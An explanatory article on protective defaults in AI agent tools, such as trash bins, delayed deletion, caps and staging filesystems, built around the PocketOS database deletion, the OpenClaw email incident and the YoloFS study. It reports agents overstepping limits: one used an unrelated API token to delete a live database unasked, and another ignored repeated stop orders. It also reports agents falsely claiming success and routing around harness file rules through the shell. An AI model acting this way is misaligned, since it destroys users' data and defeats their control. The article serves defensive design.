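# Protective defaults in AI agent tools that users did not ask for

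## What a protective default in an agent tool is

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, often many in a row. It acts through tools, programs that can delete a file, send an email or make a payment, and some of these tools do something safer than the request they receive. The deleted file goes to a trash bin. The email becomes a draft, and the payment stops at a limit. A safeguard of this sort is a *protective default* if it is on unless someone turns it off, and if it changes, delays, limits or holds up the requested action. (A tool with no delete function at all is safe too, but it contains no default, because there is nothing to switch off.)

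Users did not ask for these protections and may not notice them. This raises the question of when a tool may do less than its user asked, or something different.

### From the request to the service

Suppose the owner of a small firm types "delete the old invoices and email the clients". The model turns this into *tool calls*, single requests to a program or service such as "delete this file". The model cannot carry these out itself. The *harness*, the program that runs the model, passes each call to a tool and may check it first. The tool then connects to the service where the files or the mailbox are stored. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with agents that write code, the harness may ask the user to approve a call, then executes it and returns the result to the model, which issues the next one. A session can include hundreds of these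 rounds.

Many services offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the July 2026 version, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, which returns a result, usually some text, plus a field that marks whether the call failed. For most calls, this result is the model's only evidence of what the tool did, such as whether it deleted a file.

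A protection can sit anywhere along this path. It can be a trained habit of the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls for extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A protection can also sit in the harness, where an application can allow, deny, change or postpone a call, as Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains. Further along, MCP servers must limit the rate of calls, and they can answer a call with a request for more input instead of a result. The service at the end of the path can have its own protection, such as a trash bin.

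The position of a protective default matters because protections in the upper layers, the model and the harness, can fail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 77, the harness had rules for its own file tools, but those rules did not apply to the shell, through which an agent can type commands to the operating system. An agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool could instead run `rm`, the standard delete command. A trash bin in the service catches the file whichever way the command came, provided the service doesn't also offer permanent deletion. But the service lacks context, because it receives only an instruction to delete a numbered item, while the model receives the owner's sentence and the harness can read it too.

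Gmail lets developers either move a message to the trash or delete it permanently. Google's reference page *Method: users.messages.delete* describes the second call, which removes a message immediately and permanently, and advises, "Prefer messages.trash instead." The developer of an agent's email tool decides which call the agent's "delete" tool uses. That decision is an example of *choice architecture*, the arrangement and presetting of options, which affects what people choose. In an agent, it affects the model's choices as well as the user's, because the model picks from the available tools before the user sees anything.

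An MCP server can label each tool as read-only or destructive. MCP's own default is to treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, so a cautious harness would ask before running it. But the labels are only hints. According to the project's own blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), harnesses vary in how strictly they follow this default, and an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

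### One request under four protections

Protective defaults take four forms: substitution, delay, cap and confirmation prompt. Suppose an agent has found 212 old invoices to delete and 60 clients to email. With no protective defaults, it permanently deletes the invoices, sends the emails, gets 272 successful results and correctly reports that both jobs are done.

Under *substitution*, the tool performs a milder action in place of the requested one. The invoices go to a trash bin, where they stay restorable for, say, 30 days (a *soft delete*), and the emails become drafts. The owner sees the invoices gone from the folder, just as she would have without protection, but she can notice the change to the emails when she opens her mailbox and finds 60 drafts that no client has received. What the agent reports depends on what the tool returns. If the result is "moved to trash, restorable for 30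 days", the agent can pass that on, but a bare success message doesn't include that information. Gmail's permanent delete returns an empty response when it works, so if a tool used the trash instead and kept that format, the model couldn't tell from the result which action had occurred.

A *delay* postpones an action without changing it. The emails sit in an outbox for ten minutes and the deletion runs overnight, unless someone cancels. Until then, the invoices are still in the folder, which will puzzle an owner who has just read "deleted". It can also confuse the agent, which may start the deletion again if it lists the folder in a later step and finds 212 files it has supposedly removed. A result that reads "scheduled for 02:00" prevents both problems. A delay protects only if someone looks during the wait, because afterwards the emails go out exactly as requested.

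A *cap* is a limit on amount, number or duration beyond which the tool stops. Nylas, whose software connects applications to mailboxes, suggests starting an agent off with at most 50 sends an hour and 200 a day per mailbox. Under the hourly cap, an agent emailing 60 clients would reach the first 50 but not the last ten. If the tool returns the refusal as an error, the agent can wait an hour or tell the owner. The owner sees a half-finished job, which may be worse than one not yet begun if the email announced new prices. A cap also doesn't check content, so it would let the first 50 emails through even if they were wrong.

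With a *confirmation prompt*, nothing happens until someone answers a question. The harness shows the owner the 212 file names and waits; under Anthropic's rules for developers, the wait can last indefinitely. If she agrees, the call runs as requested and the agent gets the ordinary result. If she declines, the agent gets a refusal with a reason and may try something else. This is the only form that interrupts the user before the action, and it takes her time every time, even when she meant what she typed. It also depends on her reading the list, and people pay less attention to such questions the more often they see them (*habituation*).

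Products combine and alter these forms. *Staging*, for example, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, which amounts to a substitution with one confirmation prompt at the end. The prompt can also go to an automated checker instead of a person. Since August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has sent each tool call to such a checker by default on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the product goes back to asking the user after the checker blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session.

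### Who does not know

A protection can be silent towards the user or towards the agent, and the damage differs.

If the *user* does not know about a protective default, she may rely on an effect that never took place. For example, she may tell a client that her firm has erased his data, as he demanded, when his invoices are still in the trash. She may also spend a weekend rebuilding invoices that she could have restored from the trash with a click. If the trash empties itself after 30 days, before she learns that it exists, the default has not protected her.

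If the *agent* does not know, it reports something false. It writes that it has emailed all 60 clients when it has written 60 drafts, and it may go on to mark them as "notified" in the customer database, where the next agent or employee will find the entry and believe it. Developers can bring this about quite easily. The May 2026 text of Anthropic's page for developers shows how an application can rewrite a command before it runs, redirecting it to a sandboxed folder, and remarks that Claude, the model, "isn't told you changed anything". The November 2026 version of the page from Anthropic still lists approval with changes among the options. The same page has an alternative in which the application denies the deletion and sends the agent a message: the user would rather have the files in an archive. Now the agent can act on the change and report it correctly. (The sample code in the May text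 sends that message whenever a command contains the letters "rm". A developer who copied it unaltered would be attributing to users a wish that they never expressed.)

Either the agent or the owner can know about a protective default when the other doesn't. An owner who set up the trash bin herself won't worry if the agent reports that files were permanently deleted, because she knows they are in the bin. In the reverse case, the tool's results correctly show the agent that each file went to the trash, but the agent's summary says only "deleted the old invoices", so the owner doesn't learn that the files are recoverable.

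Two experiments on faulty tools suggest that agents cannot be relied on to catch silent changes unaided. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. When the tool returned an explicit error, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. That figure overstates how often they caught the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials without one. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result made no measurable difference.

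In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model call tools that returned nothing usable, and counted the answers that contained an unsupported value or a made-up excuse. Under a typical operator's prompt, the model gave no such answers when the tool marked its reply as an error. When the tool marked the reply "ok", the rate depended on the contents of the answer field, and it reached 45.3% when the word "redacted" replaced the value. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%.

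Sethi and colleagues tested lookups rather than deletions, and their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. Newer models may well do better. But a silent substitution is harder to detect than the redactions in their test, where the model could read the word "redacted". If a tool moves something to the trash and returns the result in the format of a deletion, the result contains no clue, and even a perfectly honest model would falsely report a deletion unless it checked the trash. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an unsupported claim that an action succeeded. Here the tool's own reply supports the false claim, so the fix is up to whoever writes that reply. This fits the view in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, that a silent failure belongs to the whole chain from agent to tool and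 not to any single part.

### Overreach, and requests meant literally

The owner in the example may not have wanted what the agent set out to do. Suppose she meant invoices past the legal retention period, but the agent took "old" to mean anything before this year, including 30 that clients haven't paid. This is *overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four coding agents went beyond harmless requests, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When asked to tidy a folder of five files, two of them rubbish, three of the four agents also deleted an old backup that held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Across the scenarios, three of the agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model inside. The fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped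 in 0.2% to 4.5%. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left this out, as requests like "delete the old invoices" usually do.

In cases like these, the protection serves the user's interests. The trash bin lets the owner recover her 30 unpaid invoices, and the only objections are to the storage, the waiting, and the extra clicks on days when nothing went wrong.

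Now suppose she meant the *literal request*, exactly what her words say. The retention period is over, a client wants his data erased, and the emails have to go out before the office closes. The agent has done as she asked, but the tool departs from her wishes. The fact that agents make mistakes cannot alone justify this, because the agent made none here. A defence needs another reason: that she may regret the deletion tomorrow, that other people have a stake in the files, or that she could have quickly switched the protection off had she known about it.

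The tool can rarely distinguish between the two situations. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. That is plainly not what most people would want, but some users do want an empty desktop. Anthropic ran into the same difficulty while developing its automated checker. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a version that looked only at the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, let through the fewest dangerous actions of the variants Anthropic tried, but it also blocked actions "the user had plainly asked for". A trash bin has the same limitation because it has no access to the user's messages.

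A developer who sets one default for everybody applies it to users with different needs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes product-level protections, which are the same for every user, from those that each user can set. One example of a product-level protection is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants the details to leave the computer. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automatic reviewer that they had little ability to inspect or control.

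## Railway's 48-hour trash bin and the deleted PocketOS database

In April 2026, Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, already had a trash bin, but it covered only some deletions. Customers who deleted a *volume*, the disk that holds a database's contents, from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to restore it. When a program deleted a volume through Railway's API, the interface software uses to send commands to the service, Railway destroyed it immediately. An AI agent deleted the PocketOS database through the API that month.

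### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found login details that did not match. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

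The agent needed an API token for that, a string of characters that identifies a program to a service, much like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also allowed every other command, including `volumeDelete`. The agent sent one call to delete the volume that held the live customer database, and nine seconds later the data was gone.

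When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the facts.

The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect their rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

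On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case of problems such as hardware failure. He did not specify which copy PocketOS's data came from.

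Sources disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane called 23 April "the day before our incident" and placed the deletion on a Friday afternoon, which fits only 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April, whereas OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), for example, carries the date 27 April.

### The same deletion by two routes

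Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had made much the same mistake. The customer explained on Railway's support forum that two volumes attached at the same place were keeping a database from starting (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). The customer deleted one of them with `volumeDelete`, but it held the live data. The post asked whether Railway could restore anything from before 20:40 on 13 April, even a raw snapshot of the disk.

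A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and "the GraphQL API bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately." Railway's developer guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, had a warning under the command that it would permanently delete the volume and all its data. The thread closed some weeks later with no recovery recorded in it.

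Railway had already built the protection both customers needed, and they went without it only because of the route their requests took. Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour window would have given him more than enough time.

In March 2025 Railway introduced a waiting period for deleted projects, which it later extended to volumes. Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) describes the mistake Railway wanted to prevent, in which someone tidying up a workspace clicks delete on the wrong project. The waiting period applied to deletions made in Railway's graphical interface but not to those made by programs, although a program is less likely than a person to pause before a destructive command.

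### Queue, notice, restore, purge

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an article Abdelwahab wrote before the PocketOS incident, describes how a delayed deletion works. The service first checks that the user is an administrator, and asks for a second login factor if the account has one. It then marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If an administrator cancels before the 48 hours run out, a background process removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, the process detaches the volume from whatever used it, destroys the data on the disk and cleans up the records. If the process hits an error, it removes the mark and reports the failure.

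The code in the article also shows that the function delayed a deletion only if it received a flag requesting the delay, the user's identity, and the number of a batch of changes. If any of these was missing, it deleted the volume immediately, so permanent deletion was the fallback. Railway staff later confirmed, in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the API call had gone to a command without a grace period.

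Railway describes a volume in the bin as frozen, so even under the 48-hour rule PocketOS would probably have gone offline until somebody restored the database. But it would have had a short outage instead of a weekend of lost bookings.

Restoring a deleted volume depends on a link emailed to the administrators. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an anonymous customer tried to recover an accidentally deleted development database by attaching its volume to another service. The command reported success, but the data stayed out of reach and the customer lost it. The emailed link would have worked. In August, egartei5 reported in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* that the database and website were running again on a reattached volume, but the deletion was still due on 12 August. Railway's answer was again to use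 the link.

The email goes to people, so an agent that deletes the wrong volume can't restore it this way unless the agent can read an administrator's mail. Someone also has to open the email within 48 hours, and a deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. PocketOS would have caught a Friday deletion in time, because its customers rent out cars on Saturdays.

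The trash bin also did not cover every kind of deletion. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) describes accidentally replacing a database volume in May. Staff explained that the grace period covered deleting a volume but not wiping one, which empties the disk and leaves it in place. Another customer, ebuka101, in *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, reported losing an environment, a complete running copy of a system, with thousands of active users. The customer had read Abdelwahab's article and expected a 48-hour window. Staff replied that the article did not cover environments and that the deletion was final. A trash bin that covers most deletions can mislead people about the rest, because someone who has restored a volume has little reason to suspect that other kinds of deletion are permanent.

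### What Railway changed, and why the backups had vanished too

Within a week, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) explains that a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes on to call the next tool.

Railway also had to fix its backups. Crane had found none of his recent ones, and he blamed Railway for storing a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab instead said that the API call set off a cascading delete, which extends to everything attached to the deleted item, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway's remedy was to delay the deletion of backups too, so the problem evidently went beyond the display. In both accounts, the backups failed as protection because deleting the volume affected them too. Railway still tells customers in its guide to database backups that they "protect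 against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself", and recommends separate exports to protect against volume deletion.

Abdelwahab acknowledged that Railway offered narrower tokens but that its interface made the broadest one the easiest to create. That too is choice architecture, and it worked against the customer. He promised only to look at the design again.

By December 2026, according to the manual for Railway's command-line tool, the command that deletes a single file from a volume "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". The manual has no such rule for deleting the whole volume, and a caller can skip the confirmation for that command with `--yes`. The likely reason for the difference is that a deleted volume goes into the trash bin, while a deleted file may be unrecoverable.

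### The case for deleting at once

Railway's old behaviour had a reasonable argument behind it. As Abdelwahab put it, a caller authenticates and calls a command, and the command runs. Companies write scripts on that understanding. A script might create a database for an automated test and delete it afterwards, dozens of times a day and unattended, so its author has to be able to rely on each step. The service can't distinguish such a script from an agent that has made a mistake, since both present a valid token. Railway had also documented that the call was permanent. On this view, PocketOS needed a token with fewer permissions, and a service that doesn't run valid commands as given becomes unreliable for everyone else.

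Crane complained that the call had no "type DELETE to confirm". One reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, replied, "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" Other readers described ways to build such a check into an API. One had built APIs that first treat a dangerous request as a dry run, returning a list of what would be deleted and a random code, and delete nothing until the caller sends the code back. Another pointed to the deletion protection on some of Amazon's cloud products, which a caller must turn off with a separate request before the deletion will go through.

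An API can have a confirmation step, but it is doubtful that one would have stopped this agent. Several readers expected that it would have sent the second request too, and an agent that had already searched an unrelated file for a token seems unlikely to stop when asked to confirm. The dry run is better than a bare "are you sure?" because its list might have shown the agent that the volume belonged to the live system. Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. That would have stopped the agent, at least if it had no access to the phone, but it would also hold up legitimate scripts that run overnight. One reader objected that if every destructive action needs a human, the provider may as well remove those commands from the API.

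A delay avoids this dilemma because it does not depend on the caller's answer. A script can send the same call as before, get the same reply and move on. Some other storage providers already delay deletion. NetApp by default keeps a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours. Amazon offers a recycle bin that holds deleted volumes for a period the customer sets, according to AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin*. Deletion at Akamai, however, is irreversible, according to its *Delete a volume*. Since practice varies this much, it is hard to argue that immediate destruction is inherent to an API.

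The contract argument still has some force when a script relies on the effects of a deletion and not just on the reply. If the next step needs the freed space, or proof that the data no longer exists, a silent two-day delay breaks the script. The usual remedy is a second command for permanent deletion, as Gmail has, which a provider could restrict to tokens with a special permission. Railway did not add one. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) wanted a volume gone, and the support bot answered that the window "cannot be shortened" and that staff could not speed it up. Since nobody can turn the delay off, it is no longer strictly a default.

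### What the bin costs someone who meant the deletion

Since the change, a new kind of complaint has become common on the forum, from people who deleted a volume and believed the deletion had failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, from August 2026, meirelon described trying to delete a leftover volume of about 116 megabytes. The command-line tool reported the deletion as successful and the API returned `true`, but the volume stayed in the list. The customer tried other methods, examined the underlying records and filed a careful bug report before learning that the first attempt had worked and the volume was being kept for 48 hours. The customer wrote that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have ended the investigation "at the first attempt instead of the fifth."

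In the other August thread, alfer-svg tried six times to delete a volume, once by attaching it to a throwaway service and deleting that service. The same project had a live database on a volume with a similar name, which the customer begged Railway not to touch. The safeguard created a new risk, because each attempt was another chance to delete the wrong volume. An agent could get stuck repeating the same attempts, much faster, unless the reply to its delete request mentions the wait.

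Other users have to wait because deleted volumes can still count against their account's limit. In May 2026 an anonymous customer could not redeploy a service for this reason, and staff confirmed in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that there was no way to force the deletion. About a year earlier, ddsna described a similar problem in *Volume limit applied on <10 volumes*, having found a button to restore a deleted volume but none to confirm its deletion. Railway fixed how it counted volumes in that case.

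It is unclear whether the customer pays for the two days. In July an employee told zunoxi (2026), in *Volume usage metric still inflated after redeploy*, that billing stops once a volume "is fully removed", which implies that it continues until then. In *Volumes still being calculated after removal*, staff had earlier said that the customer would not pay for removed volumes that still appeared in the usage figures. For most people the sum is trivial. The leftover volume in meirelon's case cost about two cents a month, so 48 hours cost roughly a tenth of a cent. The bill could matter for very large databases, or if a bin held data for months.

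If a deleted volume holds passwords or personal data, the security risk of keeping it matters more than the money, because an intruder may find whatever the provider keeps. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker decrypted stored customer variables from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces in October 2026. If a user deletes a volume because it contains a leaked key or a client's medical history, a safeguard she never asked for leaves that data exposed for two more days.

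The law may also require the deletion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances demand that an organisation erase their data "without undue delay", and the organisation normally has a month to tell them what it has done. A 48-hour bin fits easily within that month, but a 30-day bin uses up nearly all of it, and backups can last longer still. One Hacker News reader, who had wanted data erased under the GDPR, complained that companies had for years been "merely flagging" it for later deletion.

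PocketOS got its data back days after an API call that Railway had described as permanent, so a copy had survived somewhere. If a firm had used the same call to comply with an erasure request and then told its client that the data no longer existed, it would have been wrong. Railway's old API therefore didn't guarantee that deleted data was gone, even though users who deleted data by mistake had no dependable way to recover it.

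Organisations struggle to erase data even without hidden bins. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, drew on replies from 764 organisations for its report on erasure, EDPB (2026). Recurring problems included a lack of internal procedures for handling erasure requests and too little information for the people who make them. Some organisations used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data.

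### What people think "delete" does

Research on users suggests that the misunderstandings on Railway's forum are common. In *If I press delete, it's gone* (2018), Murillo, Kramm and colleagues interviewed 22 people and held two focus groups with seven experts on data deletion. They found two main views of online deletion. Some people thought only of the screen, while others also had some idea of the systems behind it. *ExD* (2023), which reviews this literature, says that people with the first view believed data was deleted if they could no longer see it. Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) traced users' failures with deletion in cloud storage to missing information, incomplete ideas of how the cloud works and badly designed controls.

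The study by Murillo and colleagues included too few interviews to show how common each view is, and it concerned online services in general rather than agents. But it explains both ways a trash bin misleads users. Users who judge by the screen believe the data no longer exists if the bin hides the item, and believe the deletion failed if the item stays in the list, as at Railway. Even meirelon, who could query Railway's records directly, took a volume's presence in a list as proof that nothing had happened.

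The experts in the 2018 study thought users need to know, among other things, how long deletion takes and what happens to backups. Telling users how long deletion takes is easier than choosing one period that suits everyone. Murillo and colleagues report that generic expiry periods "do not seem to work" and that people prefer periods they can control. Amazon's recycle bin lets customers set the period, while Railway keeps a test database and a client's medical records for the same 48 hours.

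## Holding file changes until the user accepts them

Railway's trash bin works whether or not the agent cooperates. Many users rely on something weaker: they tell the agent to ask first.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" according to Fortune (2026), was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on the programmer Willison's blog (2026). The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent then trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. She typed "Do not do that" from her phone, then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing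 a Bomb'* reports that she ran to the computer hosting the agent and killed every process on it.

Yue attributed the failure to *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. When a session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction and expose the fault.

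The emails were probably recoverable. A screenshot that Yue posted shows the agent running commands on a Gmail account, with its note beside one of them, "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", apart from a list of emails to keep. Gmail users can restore trashed mail for a while, and archiving only removes mail from the inbox. The posts on Willison's blog don't mention whether she got everything back. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, classes the case as realised harm to property. If the emails were in the trash, most of the harm was the work of sorting them out again. Archived emails would have taken longer to sort because they were mixed in with everything she had archived before.

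So the instruction failed, and the damage was limited because the agent had used a milder action than permanent deletion. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions for the model, recommends the same for files: "Prefer `trash` over `rm`". This is good advice, but it is also only an instruction, and it doesn't protect the file if the model overlooks it and runs `rm`.

The template also includes an instruction to confirm destructive actions "the user didn't ask for". This sensibly targets overreach and leaves literal requests alone, but the model has to decide what the user asked for. An agent that has lost the words "don't action" from its context may well conclude that its user requested a clean-up. The template's instruction for lost context is to reread the startup files when something needed is missing, but a model that has lost a rule may have no sign that the rule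 ever existed.

### What 290 reports show about lost files

Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 38 of these, the model ignored the instruction. One agent that had thrown away three days of work wrote that it concentrates on the problem and leaves out "checking the rules". In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the context, as Yue's did. (Some reports count under both.) A better model may follow more of the instructions it reads, but it would still miss any that the harness has removed.

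The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of the 290 reports, 205 are issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw not yet shown to have hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

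They traced the causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with many reports counted more than once. The model's most common failure was to do something other than what the user wanted. While reorganising a folder, one agent deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived. Another was told to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all the project's code. In 52 reports the harness filtered shell commands, but by their wording instead of their effect. Among the user's failures, 80 involved people approving actions out of habit, often because they were tired of answering prompts.

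One user of Cursor turned off its delete protection because it stopped the agent from clearing out duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project by mistake.

In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, nobody could fully repair the damage. 23% describe a total loss and 17% a partial one, such as a day's unsaved changes to a program. The damage took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. In one of the worst cases, an agent copied 110 legal documents stored in Apple's iCloud, but the copies were empty placeholders, and the agent then deleted the originals.

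These are shares of public complaints, so they don't measure how often agents lose files. People rarely write a bug report about a file they got back in a minute, so 40% probably overstates the share of accidents that end in permanent loss.

A more important limit for protective defaults is that Zhong and colleagues excluded every report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Their figures on deletion therefore cover only overreach. They don't measure how many people ask for a deletion, get it and regret it, or how many would be annoyed to find the file still there. A developer can cite the 40% to argue that overreach often does lasting damage, but not to justify second-guessing a user who asked for a deletion and meant it.

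### How staging works

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the *filesystem*, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their filesystem, YoloFS, is named after "YOLO mode", the nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. All the agent's commands run on top of YoloFS, so it handles a deletion the same way whichever program carries it out.

Its main mechanism is staging. Suppose an agent deletes `notes.txt` and changes a price in `prices.csv`. For the deletion, YoloFS leaves the real file alone, marks it as deleted in a table, and adds a line to a journal. For the edit, it copies `prices.csv` into a separate store and changes the copy. When the agent lists the folder, YoloFS combines the table with what is on the disk, so `notes.txt` appears to be gone and the price appears to have changed. Programs outside the session still read the original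 files.

At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. She can commit the changes to disk, discard them, or leave them staged and decide later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Within a YoloFS session, a deleted file disappears from view at once, so the agent has no reason to try deleting it again. This avoids one of the problems with Railway's bin, where people kept trying to delete a volume because it was still in the list.

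With staging alone, the user would have to find every mistake at the end, so YoloFS also takes *snapshots*. By default, it saves the state after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot without losing the whole session. The journal keeps the abandoned attempt, so the user can see what happened and the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

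Neither mechanism helps when an agent reads a password, because a read can't be undone. For such cases, YoloFS uses *progressive permission*. When a command tries to access a location with no settled rule, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user a prompt with the file and the kind of access. By default, these locations include the user's home directory. The user can answer for that one occasion or set a rule for the location, which folders inside it inherit unless they have their own. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

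Holding file changes lets the user decide about a file instead of a command, which is its advantage over an ordinary approval prompt. When a prompt shows a command, she has to work out what it will do, and most programmers would have struggled to do that for some of the commands in the reports. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations.

### Eleven traps and 112 ordinary jobs

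Zhong and colleagues built eleven small projects to test whether agents would notice damage to files. In each project, the agent had to do something routine, such as run a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes), but the command also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. In the easiest tasks, anyone who read the script could tell this would happen, while in the hardest, the harmful code was hidden in a compiled program with no source code to read.

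Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the remaining task, it took the program apart, saw the problem and asked the user. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, also failed ten. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox but gave no hint of their side effects, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight of the eleven tasks, though the researchers had not told it to look for any. It got a list of changed files after each command, and when the linter had deleted two files, it wrote that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletion. Much of the benefit seems to have come from this list, because the same model had run the same kinds of commands without it and carried on.

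In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude took for a normal part of deployment. Two other commands overwrote configuration files, and Claude thought the new contents looked right. All these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

It is less clear that a user would have rejected the changes. No people took part in the experiment; a program answered the agents' questions according to fixed rules. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short. After an hour's work on a large project, the list could cover hundreds of files. The changes that got past the agent were the ones that looked plausible, so a tired reviewer could easily accept them too.

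The second test checked whether the protection interfered with ordinary jobs. It used 112 of them, each a single operation such as copying, reading or deleting a file.

| Set-up | Jobs completed | Questions to the user per job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS never prompted the user about changes inside the project folder, because the user could still reject them later. But the researchers counted only prompts that an agent needs answered before it can continue. They did not count the review at the end of the session, which is the main thing staging requires of a user. Codex did equally well by this measure without staging, because it prompted only when a command had to leave its sandbox. The case for YoloFS over Codex therefore depends on the eleven traps,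 not on fewer interruptions.

Staging caused little slowdown. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the noticeable delay was the extra 3.5 seconds needed to commit more than 100,000 files.

### What staging misses, and whom it delays

Staging can hold back only changes to files on the disk. If an agent sends an email or calls another company's API, the effect is immediate, so YoloFS could not have saved the PocketOS database. Staging also cannot undo a leak. Leaks of passwords and other secrets made up 17% of the harm in the study's incidents and attacks, and the permission questions are a user's only protection against them.

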